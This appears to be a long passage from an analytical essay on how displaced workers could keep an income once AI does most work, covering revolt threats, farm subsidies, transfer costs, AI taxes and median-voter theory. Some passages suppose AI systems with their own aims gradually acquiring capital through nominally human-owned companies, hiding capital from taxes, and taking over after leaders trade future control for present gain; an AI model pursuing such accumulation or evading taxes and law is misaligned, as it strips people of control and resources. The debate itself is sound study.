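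An elite can't always prevent a revolt with payments alone, because the threat of revolt comes and goes. Suppose a successful revolt would make each worker 1,000 dollars a year better off for good, and workers value a dollar next year at 90 cents today. The revolt is then worth 10,000 dollars to each worker. If workers could revolt in any year, the elite could buy them off with 1,000 dollars a year each.

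But suppose workers get the chance to revolt only about one year in ten, perhaps during a slump or after a lost war, and the elite can afford at most 3,000 dollars per worker in any year. Everyone knows the payments will stop when the danger passes. Workers can therefore expect 3,000 dollars now and a one-in-ten chance of 3,000 dollars in each later year, worth 5,700 dollars in all. Since that is less than 10,000, they revolt. The elite would like to promise more, but nobody would believe the promise. The elite can solve this by giving workers the vote, so that workers help set taxes in the quiet years.

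Ova cites Aidt and Jensen (2014) as the main test of this theory. They found that European countries were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events abroad, as one would expect if frightened elites were making concessions.

Ova also argues that people revolt over a sharp fall in living standards, but that the threat passes as they get used to being poorer. If their sense of loss halves every two years, and they are no longer willing to revolt once it falls to an eighth of its original size, the danger lasts six years. Using speeds of adjustment from research on happiness, Ova calculates that it usually lasts four to nine years. Displaced workers might therefore be most dangerous to a government soon after losing their jobs, and much less so a decade later, even if their incomes never recovered.

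The claim that elites pay only what they must is hard to accept as it stands. According to Ova, the US and Finland had almost the same inequality before taxes and benefits in 2019, with Gini coefficients of about 0.51 on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has all the income). After taxes and benefits, the coefficient was 0.395 in the US and 0.273 in Finland. Ova warns that differences in pensions and employment explain part of the similarity before tax. Even so, if fear of revolt fully explained redistribution, elites in Finland would have to fear it much more than elites in the US.

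Automated policing would weaken whatever part of redistribution rests on fear of revolt. In the example above, suppose it cut a revolt's chance of success to one in ten. The revolt would then be worth 1,000 dollars to each worker on average, before counting the risk of prison or death. The elite could prevent it with a single payment of 1,000 dollars to each worker, without giving anyone the vote.

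Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, adds that unrest would do the elite less damage. Riots and strikes used to stop factories, but people can't stop production by withdrawing labour that nobody uses. He concludes that elites would have no incentive to support a basic income, though he presents this as part of a worst case, not as the most likely future.

Carvalho reports research by Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after unrest and that these purchases quelled it. This supports the claim that AI makes protest harder. But cameras that help human police deal with local protests are very different from a police force that needs no humans, so the finding is little evidence that a government could safely ignore its whole population.

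Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt could protect people for long. A ruler who has bought off his subjects can go back to repressing them, and AI would help him spot opposition early. This worry applies most clearly to autocracies. The model's prediction is less bleak where people already have the vote, because the vote was supposed to bind the elite after the threat of revolt had passed. It is much less certain that the vote would still bind an elite that never expected to face that threat again.

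### Who would still hold power?

Tom Davidson, who wrote *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts much of this, including that states would lose an incentive to look after citizens whose labour had no economic value. But he argues that humans as a whole would not lose power unless the AI systems themselves were working against them.

His economic argument is that when wages disappear, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. AI could invest on their behalf as skilfully as anyone. Even if AI systems earned wages, people could keep making more of these systems by building more computers, and competition would push the wages down towards the cost of running them, leaving the systems little to save. If AI systems did earn a great deal, governments could tax those earnings at more than 50 percent and give the money to people.

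Kulveit replied that property rights and taxes both depend on a state that enforces them, so people would be relying on the state more than before. Davidson asked why they would rely on it more, since property already depends entirely on the state. A co-author answered for Kulveit that wages limit the damage when the state fails. Someone who loses his savings but can still work won't starve, whereas a pensioner who loses his pension might. This seems right, and it matters for transfers because people with no other income can't withstand even a short interruption in payments.

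The same co-author pointed out that most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Davidson's side gave the good reply that the same rules would shut out most AI systems too. If only a few people can make the best investments, they will become a small group of very rich humans, as Davidson predicts.

Kulveit also doubted that owning something on paper would mean controlling it. Britain's tax office collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has almost no say over how the government spends it. Another commenter objected that English kings didn't lose power gradually and peacefully. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later kings gave up power partly because they knew what had happened to those two. The royal family still kept its palaces after losing power, which complicates the view that transfers must end when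 power does.

Davidson's political argument starts from the fact that a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments of the most powerful countries. If AI systems did what these leaders wanted, the leaders could ask them for honest advice, learn that humans were about to lose control, and agree to compete less hard. They would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Davidson guesses that scenarios in which every human loses power, even though AI does as its makers wish, are a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. He adds that a slow process leaves time to study and correct it.

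Kulveit thinks this picture misunderstands large institutions. The person at the top often serves the institution more than he directs it, and an AI system working for a government department would serve the department. Davidson wonders why the people at the top wouldn't notice this and change the system's goals. Another co-author thinks leaders might see the problem and go ahead anyway. A ruler could accept a century of wealth and power knowing that AI would take over afterwards, and his rivals might have to make the same bargain to keep up. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate could fail to agree on how to share the gains.

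Davidson tried to build the best case for the other side and found it more convincing than he had expected, though he still thought the outcome was not very likely. His argument seems stronger than his opponents' on the narrow question of whether all humans would lose power while AI did what its owners wanted. His opponents show that leaders could let this happen by mistake, but not that they probably would.

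But this disagreement matters less for displaced people than it might seem, because Davidson's owners are a small fraction of humanity and his argument doesn't imply that they would have to share. He thinks governments could easily tax AI earnings and pass the money on, but he also expects power to concentrate among the people who would pay the most in such taxes. In his scenario, unlike the one Kulveit and colleagues fear, humans stay in charge, so people who depend on transfers can at least appeal to the sympathy of other humans.

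### What farmers can and cannot show

A group's political influence does not simply follow its share of output. Support for a single occupation, at least, can grow as its contribution shrinks, as it did for South Korea's farmers. Kulveit and colleagues come close to saying that influence does follow output when they write that a state has less need to cater to voters as the average person contributes less in taxes.

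But Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with what happens when states stop needing people in general, which never happened while farming declined. Labour's share of national output stayed fairly steady. Carvalho notes that workers' share of US income has recently fallen to its lowest level since the Great Depression, but it is still far above zero. People who left the land found other work, and the state still needed them as factory workers, taxpayers and soldiers. We therefore can't infer from the farm record what happens when labour's share collapses.

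Defenders of the farm precedent can reasonably reply that states may have needed people in general but had little need for so many farmers. A government that cared only about usefulness could have stopped supporting its farmers and looked after everyone else. No rich country did so, which suggests that needing most people somehow protects the rest.

Farmers have probably been able to win transfers because states can't easily reserve the benefits of democracy for useful people, though this is an inference. Elections, courts and the freedom to form a lobby came about partly because states needed their populations, and farmers could use them like anyone else. A government that took the vote away from farmers would have alarmed every other group that might be next. If this is right, other people's usefulness protected farmers, and displaced humans would lose that protection once AI had replaced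 nearly everyone.

Democratic institutions, once they exist, may also protect people whether or not the state needs them. The farm record fits this explanation equally well, because farmers had both working democratic institutions and states that needed labour. Communist governments that subsidised farmers don't show which explanation is right, since they needed workers, soldiers and officials as much as democracies did.

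Pensioners are a harder case for the simple idea than farmers, since most of them produce nothing for the market. Carvalho cites work by Engelhardt and Gruber showing that poverty among older Americans fell from 30 to 13 percent between 1967 and 2000, entirely because of higher Social Security benefits. But pensioners, like farmers, live in a society that runs on other people's labour. Workers pay for those benefits, and most expect to collect a pension one day.

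Farmers could also leave farming, as millions of people did over the twentieth century. A farmer who lost his subsidy could sell his land and look for a job. Displaced humans would have nothing to sell and no employer to go to, so their bargaining position would be weaker than farmers' ever was.

The farm precedent is therefore most useful for the early part of the transition, when AI has replaced some workers and states still rely on the others. *Position* urges governments to pass AI taxes during this period, before they lose their incentive to do so. People who had already lost their jobs could then campaign alongside people whom employers and governments still needed, much as farmers always have.

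## Who would pay, and how heavy the burden would be

Farm support costs other people little because farmers are few. Displaced humans could become most of the population, and then only economic growth could make supporting them cheap. The burden would therefore depend on how much richer the economy has become by the time people need the money, and on whether the payments they receive rise with it.

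### What growth does to the bill

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year and 60 of that goes to workers, roughly as in the United States. AI then takes over all the work, and the government pays people what they used to earn. If output hasn't grown, the payments cost 60 percent of it. If output has grown tenfold, they cost 6 percent, and if it has grown a hundredfold, they cost 0.6 percent.

This assumes that people go on accepting 60. If payments rise in step with output, they take 60 percent of it however rich the economy becomes. Payments that grow at about half the rate of output fall in between:

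| Output compared with today | Payments stay at 60 | Payments grow half as fast as output | Payments keep pace with output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 10 times larger | 6% | 19% | 60% |
| 100 times larger | 0.6% | 6% | 60% |

The farm record suggests that people wouldn't settle for the fixed sum, since farmers turned to politics when their incomes fell behind other people's. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) surveys proposals for an economy in which AI can do every job. Growiec and his colleagues expect nearly all income to go to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots, so they favour, among other policies, a basic income that rises with capital income and is funded by taxes on capital. This would limit inequality more than a fixed sum, but the burden would never become light.

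How heavy the burden feels also depends on what the payers compare it with. If output stays at 100 and AI does all the work, the owners' income rises from 40 to 100. A 60 percent tax takes it back to 40. That leaves the owners no worse off than before, apart from what they spent on the AI, but few of them would compare their after-tax income with what they earned before AI.

The example makes the harsh assumption that human work earns nothing. In a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could do the same work. Labour's share of output still tends to zero in the long run, because computing power keeps growing and output grows with it. So we can't judge how much help people would need from a vanishing labour share alone.

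### Losing the work before the boom

Direct payments to US farmers in 2026 come to about 0.14 percent of national output. Output would have to grow more than 400-fold before a fixed transfer equal to 60 percent of today's output fell to that share. Even if output grew 15 percent a year, this would take over 40 years, and people would need the money from the start.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), by economists at the AI company Anthropic, gives the most detailed figures for the early years. It models the US economy up to 2030 as AI takes over "cognitive" work, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. It presents three scenarios without assigning them probabilities. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy is growing by 15 percent a year, and output is 32 percent higher than it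 would have been without AI. Labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Workers as a whole still earn about what they would have earned without AI, because 45 percent of 132 is roughly the same as 60 percent of 100.

But cognitive workers' total pay is 31 percent lower than it would have been without AI, and nearly one in five is unemployed. Electricians, builders and others whose work AI doesn't touch gain almost as much as cognitive workers lose. Korinek and colleagues calculate that making up the cognitive workers' losses would take about 9 percent of output, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined. Everyone else would still be more than 20 percent better off. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language version of the study, puts output in this scenario at 44.4 trillion dollars, so the transfer would be about 4 trillion dollars,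 some ninety times the direct payments to farmers.

Korinek and colleagues write that transfers on this scale in response to technological change "have no precedent". Transfers would reach this scale after four years of extraordinary growth, while most people were still working.

Transfers could be harder to pay for if AI raises output only a little. In a footnote, Korinek and colleagues consider AI that mostly replaces workers instead of helping them, creates no new tasks for people, and arrives when the economy is slow to add capital. Output is then only 7.2 percent higher than without AI, and protecting cognitive workers' incomes would use up 84 percent of the gain. The transfer, between 5 and 6 percent of output, is smaller than in the extreme scenario, but it leaves little of the gain for everyone else. Workers could well be displaced before transfers become easy to afford, because AI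 that is only slightly cheaper than a worker can replace him while making the economy only slightly richer.

All these figures come from a simple model that leaves out advances in robotics and doesn't follow individual workers. Some of the economists who reviewed it thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

The economist Alex Tabarrok is more optimistic. In *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), he calculates how far labour's share of output could fall before workers as a group lost out. If AI raised growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, output after ten years would be more than twice what it would otherwise have been, so labour's share could fall from 60 to 28.2 percent without making workers worse off. In a scenario based on the views of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the share falls to 22.9 percent, and the government would need to transfer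 only the difference, 5.3 percent of output.

By the same method, the transfer would be much larger if AI took all the work. With labour's share at zero and growth still at 10 percent, it would be the whole 28 percent after ten years. Tabarrok himself says that redistribution becomes very difficult if labour's share collapses while growth stays ordinary.

He also thinks the 9 percent figure makes the problem look too hard. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026), he points out that a retiring accountant doesn't have to retrain as a nurse, and a young person can choose nursing from the start. This is a fair point over ten years, though he admits it does little by 2030. He also suggests helping workers by taxing consumption instead of wages. When labour gets 45 percent of income, workers do roughly 45 percent of the spending, so they save 55 cents for each dollar of tax moved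 from wages to consumption. But a wage tax cut can't help someone with no wage, and as wages disappear, there is less wage tax to cut.

His historical precedents are weaker. US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of output in 2020, but during an emergency that everyone expected to end. Britain paid about 5 percent of its output in compensation when it abolished slavery, but it paid only once, and the money went to slaveowners, who had many allies in Parliament. Both cases show that a government can find large sums quickly, but neither comes close to 9 percent of output every year for people who have lost their economic importance.

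### Shareholders, founders and machines

When most income comes from capital, the owners of that capital would pay for the transfers. They could be many human shareholders, a few very rich people, or AI systems that hold assets themselves.

If everyone owned an equal stake in AI firms, nobody would need a transfer, because a tax on the firms would take from each person exactly what the payment gave back. In general, if the government gives everyone an amount *T* and raises the money in proportion to shareholdings, a person who owns *w* times the average holding gains

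*T* × (1 − *w*)

Anyone who owns less than the average amount of stock would gain on balance from transfers funded by a tax on AI firms. In the US that is nearly everyone. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no shares. Most of the others own far less than the average. Poorer Americans keep about half their wealth in their homes, which AI does little to make more productive.

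Ownership of young AI companies is even more concentrated, because they sell shares privately to founders, employees and large investors. Private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent today. Trammell and Patel expect it to keep rising as firms' value depends more on secret technology, which outsiders can't easily assess.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed taking half of the largest AI companies from their owners through a one-time 50 percent tax, paid in stock to a public fund, as PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) describes. At the companies' present value, the fund would be worth around 7 trillion dollars and would at first pay out 5 percent a year, or 1,000 dollars per person, according to McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*. The total, about 350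 billion dollars a year, is roughly 2 percent of what Americans now earn from work. At that payout rate, the fund would have to grow about fiftyfold to replace all wages.

The cost to each payer would still be large. Each year, the 350 billion dollars would take about 2,000 dollars from each of 170 million workers, or 350 million from each of a thousand large shareholders.

AI systems that held assets themselves would be stranger payers. Growiec and colleagues note that gains going to an autonomous AI affect inequality within a country the same way as gains going to foreigners, because nobody in the country receives them. A government that taxed such a system would be taking money from something that isn't a citizen and possibly can't suffer from the loss, so it's unclear whether the tax should be called a burden.

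### The landed aristocracy and the slow loss of ownership

The law doesn't currently let AI systems own anything, and Davidson argued that humans would keep the capital because AI could invest on their behalf. The history of Europe's landed aristocracy casts doubt on this. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats dominated politics and owned most of the capital, which was land. Factories and railways needed a lot of capital, so the aristocrats seemed ideally placed to own the new economy. But within a century or two they had become a minor part of it, in some countries without a political revolution.

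Landlords lost ground partly because the growth was in things they didn't own. A landlord knew what a field of wheat would yield, so he could set a rent that took nearly all the farmer's surplus. He didn't know what a cotton mill on the same field would earn, so the mill owner, who did, could pay a rent based on the value of farmland, keep the difference and build another mill. AI systems that ran new businesses might likewise understand those businesses far better than human investors could, and so keep a little of the profit each time. If each round of investment left 1 percent of ownership with newcomers, the original owners' share would halve in 69 rounds.

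Many aristocratic families are still rich. This is only a limited objection, because these are the survivors, and plenty of other families lost everything to revolution or land reform. Still, the survivors show that a group's share of the economy can shrink while its members live better than their ancestors did. The same could be true of humans who owned a small part of an immense economy.

A better objection is that the mill owners were working for themselves. Aristocrats would have kept far more if every industrialist had been a loyal steward who handed over the profits, as AI systems that did what their owners wanted would be. The aristocrats also lost out to other people, who had the right to own mills. For humans to lose ownership altogether, AI systems would need their own aims and some way to hold property, either legally or through companies that humans own only on paper.

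These conditions are plausible. *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, lists three assumptions behind their scenario of rich human dynasties: humans remain the main owners of capital, they invest sensibly even though AI outthinks them, and everyone keeps respecting property claims, however large.

Even if all this failed, humans could lose ownership slowly. Suppose AI systems start with 1 percent of all capital, and everyone earns 10 percent a year. If humans spend a fifth of their earnings and the AI systems spend nothing, the AI systems take 250 years to own half. If the AI systems also invest better and earn 15 percent, they take 73 years. Humans would therefore almost certainly pay for the first transfers, and the aristocracy seems a poor guide to that question. It is more relevant to whether anyone could still collect the money a few generations later.

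### What governments could tax

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and employers who automate. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reports that US progressives' proposals include a tax on the energy data centres use. Some of the likely payers are open to such taxes. *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (Hogg, 2026) reports that Amodei has suggested funding a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains.

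Wages, which governments tax most heavily now, would stop being much use. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on wages could raise, as a share of output:

maximum revenue = *λ* / (1 + *ελ*)

Here *λ* is labour's share of output and *ε* measures how strongly people cut their hours when take-home pay falls. If *ε* is 0.5, a wage tax could raise at most 46 percent of output when labour's share is 60 percent, and less than 10 percent when that share is 10 percent.

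Korinek and Lockwood would tax consumption first, because a tax on spending doesn't discourage saving. Suppose someone has 100 dollars, which would grow to 110 if she saved it for a year. With a 25 percent sales tax, she can buy goods worth 80 dollars now or 88 next year, so waiting still gets her 10 percent more. If the government instead took half her investment income, waiting would get her only 5 percent more, and she might not bother. Since saving pays for new machines, a tax on ordinary returns to capital slows growth. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore use it only as a supplement while humans are still the main consumers.

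By one estimate, replacing all current US taxes would take a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent. By the same arithmetic, a transfer of 9 percent of output would add 13.5 percentage points. The resulting tax would be heavy but conceivable.

Rents are another attractive target for taxation. In economics, a rent is income beyond what it takes to get someone to do something. A landowner whose field sits on rare minerals earns a rent, as does a monopolist who charges far more than his costs plus a normal profit. A tax on that extra income doesn't reduce the amount of land or drive away useful investment, so the rate could in principle approach 100 percent. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that rents from satellite orbits and unique datasets might one day be worth taxing too. But in practice it is hard to tell a rent from the reward for a risky investment that paid off.

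Income from land and natural resources can't cover everything, though. Trammell and Patel put it at about 5 percent of world income. In the example with wages of 60, a government that took all of it could replace the lost wages only once output had grown twelvefold.

The proposal with the most momentum is probably a tax on tokens, the small chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. AI companies usually bill customers by the token, and *Position* proposes a percentage surcharge on these bills. It would apply only to final consumers, because taxing businesses' use of AI would discourage production. Korinek and Lockwood agree, and regard such a tax as another consumption tax. A bill in the US House of Representatives would tax tokens to pay for jobs in construction, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*).

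### Harvesting an AI that owns itself

A consumption tax would fail if those who earned money spent hardly any of it. Korinek and Lockwood imagine a later stage in which AI systems, or a few owners who already have everything they want, reinvest nearly all they earn. The government would then have to tax capital itself. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, because whatever people take now can't keep growing.

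In their model, a single AI owns all the capital, *K*. Each year, after the AI has spent what it wants on its own goals, the capital grows by a factor *G*. The government takes a fraction *τ* and gives it to people, who have no other income. What they receive in year *t* is

*τGK* × [(1 − *τ*)*G*]^*t*

A higher tax gives people a larger share each year but leaves less to grow. Korinek and Lockwood assume that a 10 percent rise in income is worth the same to people however rich they are, and that people value next year's wellbeing at a fraction *β* of this year's. Adding up all future years, the part of people's welfare that depends on the tax is

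ln *τ* / (1 − *β*) + *β* ln(1 − *τ*) / (1 − *β*)²

The first term is the benefit of a larger share, and the second is the cost of slower growth. The sum is greatest when

*τ* = 1 − *β*

This is the human discount rate, which measures how much less people value a benefit for each year it is delayed. Economists often put it at about 4 percent, so the best tax takes about 4 percent of the AI's capital each year. *G* has dropped out, so the best tax rate doesn't depend on how productive the AI is. When the AI is more productive, waiting brings a larger return, but people will also be richer later, which gives them less reason to wait. Under these assumptions, the two effects cancel.

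A 4 percent tax on capital is larger than it sounds, but it wouldn't replace wages at once. Suppose output is 100, capital is worth 400, and capital would grow by 20 percent a year without the tax. The government collects 4 percent of 480, or about 19, which is nearly a quarter of the year's gain. People who used to earn 60 would get less than a third of their old income. Their payments would then grow by about 15 percent a year and pass 60 after eight years. Under the "best" tax, people would endure a long lean period for the sake of a rich future, and the model doesn't cover how they would get through it.

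If people are less willing to wait, the tax should be higher. Korinek and Lockwood show that the best rate is about 11 percent under an assumption they consider more realistic about how people trade income now against income later. In the same example, people would start with a little over 50, and their payments would grow by about 7 percent a year.

Both results assume that the government can set the rate and collect the money. The AI in the model doesn't hide its capital, move it abroad or try to change the law.

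### Payers who can leave

AI firms could avoid paying for transfers much more easily than consumers can avoid paying more for bread under a wheat tariff, because most consumers can't easily shop in another country. *Position* notes that multinational technology companies already avoid tax by transferring their software and patents to subsidiaries in low-tax countries. AI firms could do the same with their models.

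Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make capital even more mobile. Investors rarely need to move a factory, because they can build the next one elsewhere. When capital grows by 5 percent a year, a low-tax country takes about a decade to end up with twice as much as a high-tax country that started out equal. If capital doubled every year, this would take less than a year. Factories also have to be near skilled workers now, but robots could run them almost anywhere, perhaps even at sea or in space.

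Capital flight could sharply limit how much a tax raises. Suppose AI does all the work in a country and the country's capital earns 100. If each percentage point of tax drives away 2 percent of the capital, revenue is highest at a rate of 25 percent. At that rate half the capital leaves, and the government collects 12.50. If each point drives away 5 percent, the best rate is 10 percent and the government collects only 5. Both sums are far below the 60 that workers used to earn.

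Countries could avoid this by agreeing on a common tax. Trammell and Patel think countries would have strong reasons to do so, but that the agreement would become harder to enforce. Today's tax havens stay small because they have few workers. In an automated world, a country that attracted enough capital might outgrow all the others combined, and then they could not punish it for undercutting their tax rate.

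Taxes on consumption are safer, because customers move less readily than capital does. *Position* recommends collecting token taxes where people use the AI rather than where a company keeps its computers. A firm could then escape the tax only by giving up its customers. Countries with no AI companies of their own would also collect revenue. But the tax works only while people have money to spend, and it would barely affect an AI firm that sells mostly to other AI firms.

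### Many gainers and few payers

The American political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or are spread over many. He expected each combination to produce a different kind of politics. The examples here apply his grid to farm support and to AI:

| | Few people pay | Many people pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Few people gain** | Interest-group politics: makers of medical AI pay to retrain radiologists | Client politics: shoppers and taxpayers support farmers |
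| **Many people gain** | Entrepreneurial politics: AI firms pay for a universal income | Majoritarian politics: a general sales tax pays for a universal income |

Farm support is a standard example of client politics, since each farmer has a lot at stake and each shopper very little. A universal income paid for by AI firms would reverse this. The whole population would benefit, so each person would be tempted to free-ride, while the bill would fall on a handful of companies with billions at stake. The farm precedent therefore counts against displaced humans, because the AI firms, like the farmers, are the small group with a lot at stake.

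Such policies do sometimes pass. Wilson thought they needed a political entrepreneur, someone who could rouse a public that wouldn't organise by itself, often after a scandal or a disaster. One of his examples was Ralph Nader's campaign for safer cars in the 1960s. Sanders could perhaps do this for AI, although $1,000 a year may not be enough to rouse many people.

Unlike shoppers, someone who lived entirely on a universal income would have as much at stake as any dairy farmer, and there could be hundreds of millions of such people. Wilson's grid puts benefits to many people in the same category whether each person gets a little or a lot. A group that large would still struggle with free-riding, but not with ignorance or indifference.

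Governments could also try to make the politics more like farm politics by choosing a less visible tax. A token tax is the closest thing to a tariff on wheat, since people would pay it a few cents at a time as part of a price, and many would never notice. But the same people would still bear the cost. If everyone receives the same payment and most people have little else to live on, most people get back more than they pay in tax. The net cost falls on the few who spend far more than the average, and they would notice it because they can afford good accountants.

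## If only humans vote

Farmers in a rich country need support from people who don't farm. As long as AI systems can't vote, displaced humans would need such support only until they became most of the electorate. They could then win elections without a lobby, so the theory of how majorities vote on taxes is a better guide to what they could get than the example of farm lobbies.

### What the median voter wants

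The standard theory comes from Meltzer and Richard's *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (1981). In their model, the government taxes all earnings at one rate and divides the proceeds equally among everyone. The less people earn, the higher the tax they want. If everyone votes, the winning rate is therefore the one that suits the median voter, who earns more than half the electorate and less than the other half. He and everyone richer would vote down a higher rate, and he and everyone poorer would vote down a lower one.

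The median voter doesn't take everything, because people work less when they keep less of what they earn. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2015), in *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality*, use a simplified version in which taxes waste some income. Suppose a tax at rate *t* wastes *t*²/2 of mean income, so a 10 percent tax wastes half a percent and a 40 percent tax wastes 8 percent. If mean income is *m*, a voter who earns *y* ends up with

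(1 − *t*)*y* + *tm* − (*t*²/2)*m*

Each small increase in the rate costs him an amount proportional to *y* and brings him an amount proportional to (1 − *t*)*m*. He wants the rate to rise until these are equal, which happens at

*t* = 1 − *y*/*m*

If mean income is 100 and the median voter earns 70, he wants a tax of 30 percent. The government then pays everyone 25.5, and his income rises to 74.5. If he earns only 10, he wants a tax of 90 percent, which raises his income to 50.5. The tax he wants triples, while his gain from it grows ninefold, from 4.5 to 40.5. A displaced majority would therefore have much more reason than today's voters to put this issue above all others.

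Meltzer and Richard found that a median voter who doesn't work at all would choose the tax rate that raises the most money. But their model has no capital, and in an AI-run economy nearly all income would come from capital. A tax couldn't make people without work work less, but it could discourage investment or drive capital abroad. Acemoglu and colleagues treat the threat of capital flight as an increase in the waste from taxation. If taxation wasted twice as much at every rate, a median voter with a tenth of the mean income would want a tax of 45 percent instead of 90.

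### While the displaced are a minority

Imagine 100 voters with a mean income of 100. Ninety are workers who earn 60 each, and ten are owners who receive the rest of the income. The median voter is a worker and wants a tax of 40 percent. Suppose AI then replaces the workers one at a time and their wages go to the owners. After 49 workers have lost their jobs, the median voter is still a worker who earns 60, so the winning rate is still 40 percent. Once 51 have lost their jobs, the median voter earns nothing, and the formula gives a rate of 100 percent.

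Real politics would change more gradually, partly because workers would see displacement coming. A worker who thought he had a 50 percent chance of losing his job would expect to earn 30, not 60, and would want a tax of 70 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues cite Moene and Wallerstein (2001), who argued that most redistribution in democracies is social insurance of this kind. Displaced people could therefore have allies well before they became a majority. Farmers lacked this advantage because few people in other jobs expected to become farmers.

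Early automation could also turn the majority against transfers. Acemoglu and colleagues compare two societies, each with three groups of equal size. The groups have incomes of 2, 3 and 7 in the first society and 0, 4 and 8 in the second, so the mean is 4 in both. The median voter in the first wants a tax of 25 percent. The second is more unequal, but its median voter wants no tax because he earns the mean. AI could have this effect if it ruined some workers while those in the middle gained, as electricians and builders do in Anthropic's extreme scenario.

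A majority that still had jobs might also keep the money for itself. Director's law, which the economist George Stigler attributed to his colleague Aaron Director, is the idea that democracies take from both the rich and the poor to benefit the middle class. Suppose that 30 of the 100 voters have lost their jobs, 60 still earn 60 each, and ten owners receive the rest. If everyone must get the same payment, the workers vote for a 40 percent tax, and each displaced person receives 32. If the workers can restrict the payment to themselves, they vote for a 64 percent tax and receive about 73 each, and the displaced get nothing. A rule that everyone gets the same payment would therefore protect displaced people while they are a minority. Farmers, by contrast, have benefited from payments that only farmers could claim.

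Pensioners could help the displaced form a majority sooner. Meltzer and Richard suggest that growth in the number of people on social security has had much the same effect as giving the vote to more poor people. But they add that a pensioner with a large income from property favours taxes on wages and opposes taxes on property. As wages disappeared, more tax would have to come from capital, and retired people who lived on their shares might side with the owners of AI firms.

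Democracy might also fail before the displaced became a majority. Transformer notes that German unemployment was just over 30 percent in 1933, when Hitler took power, and that trust in political institutions fell in Portugal, Greece and Spain as unemployment rose in the early 2010s. All three remained democracies, so high unemployment is not enough to destroy one. Still, a displaced minority could vote for something other than a transfer. It could also join worried workers in trying to stop automation altogether, as Senator Josh Hawley has proposed for self-driving cars and trucks.

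### How well the prediction has held

Meltzer and Richard's theory implies that taxes should rise when poorer people gain the vote, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Acemoglu and colleagues followed 184 countries between 1960 and 2010 and compared those that became democracies with those that didn't. In the long run, democracy raised tax revenue as a share of output by about 16 percent, for example from 20 percent to about 23. But they found no robust effect on inequality. This may be partly because the inequality data are weak, and possibly also because much of the extra money didn't go to the poor.

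The theory also implies that democracies will redistribute more when the median voter's income is further below the mean. The evidence for this prediction is weaker. Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro noted in *Inequality and the Size of Government* (2017) that researchers have often rejected it. Gouveia and Masia (1998), in *Does the Median Voter Model Explain the Size of Government?*, found little support for it in data on US states from 1979 to 1991. Luo (2021), in *Inequality and the size of US state government*, also reports that state data contradict it, and revises the model so that inequality can come from capital income as well as wages. The revision matters here because AI would probably increase inequality mainly through capital.

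*On the Size of U.S. Government* has the most favourable result. It adds saving and repeated elections to the model and fits it to the postwar US economy, and the total transfers it predicts are close to the actual total. But matching one country's total is a weaker test than explaining why transfers differ between states or countries.

Voters may not want what their incomes would suggest. *Democratic redistribution and rule of the majority* (Corneo and Neher, 2015) used surveys to measure how much redistribution people wanted, without assuming that they cared only about money. Most democracies delivered the amount that the median voter wanted, and better-functioning democracies were more likely to do so. So the theory may be wrong about what voters want, rather than about whether the majority gets its way. The exceptions, where governments followed a minority's wishes, arose when voters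 had to choose redistribution and moral values as a package. For example, a poor Catholic might vote for a Catholic party that opposes the taxes he would like. Low turnout among the poor didn't explain these exceptions.

Displacement should weaken some of these reasons for voting against one's own income. A voter who could gain 40 percent of mean income from a tax has more reason to put it ahead of religion than one who could gain 4 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that some poor people also oppose high taxes because they hope to become rich, and that hope would be harder to sustain if no one needed their work.

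Political parties might still fail to offer the transfer. Horn, Haselmayer and Klüser (2025), in *Why Inequalities Persist*, classified 850,000 statements by parties in 12 rich countries between 1970 and 2020. Left-wing parties put more emphasis on economic equality when inequality was rising, but not when it was high and steady. They also didn't respond when the gains went to the very richest, as the gains from AI might. Horn and his co-authors suggest that newspapers report changes rather than steady conditions, that people come to see existing inequality as fair, and that poorer people vote less in unequal countries. They couldn't test these explanations directly, and party statements are not policies. But if the pattern continued, displaced people would have their best chance while inequality was still rising. They could miss it if they became a majority only after inequality had settled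 at a high level.

### Formal power and real power

Policy depends on real power as well as the formal power of the vote. In an overview of recent work, Stanford CDDRL (2026), a research centre on democracy, concludes that democracy alone does not produce redistribution. In a summary for VoxEU, Acemoglu and his co-authors concede that Director's law can't explain why US policy failed to offset rising inequality, because so much of the gain went to the very rich rather than the middle class.

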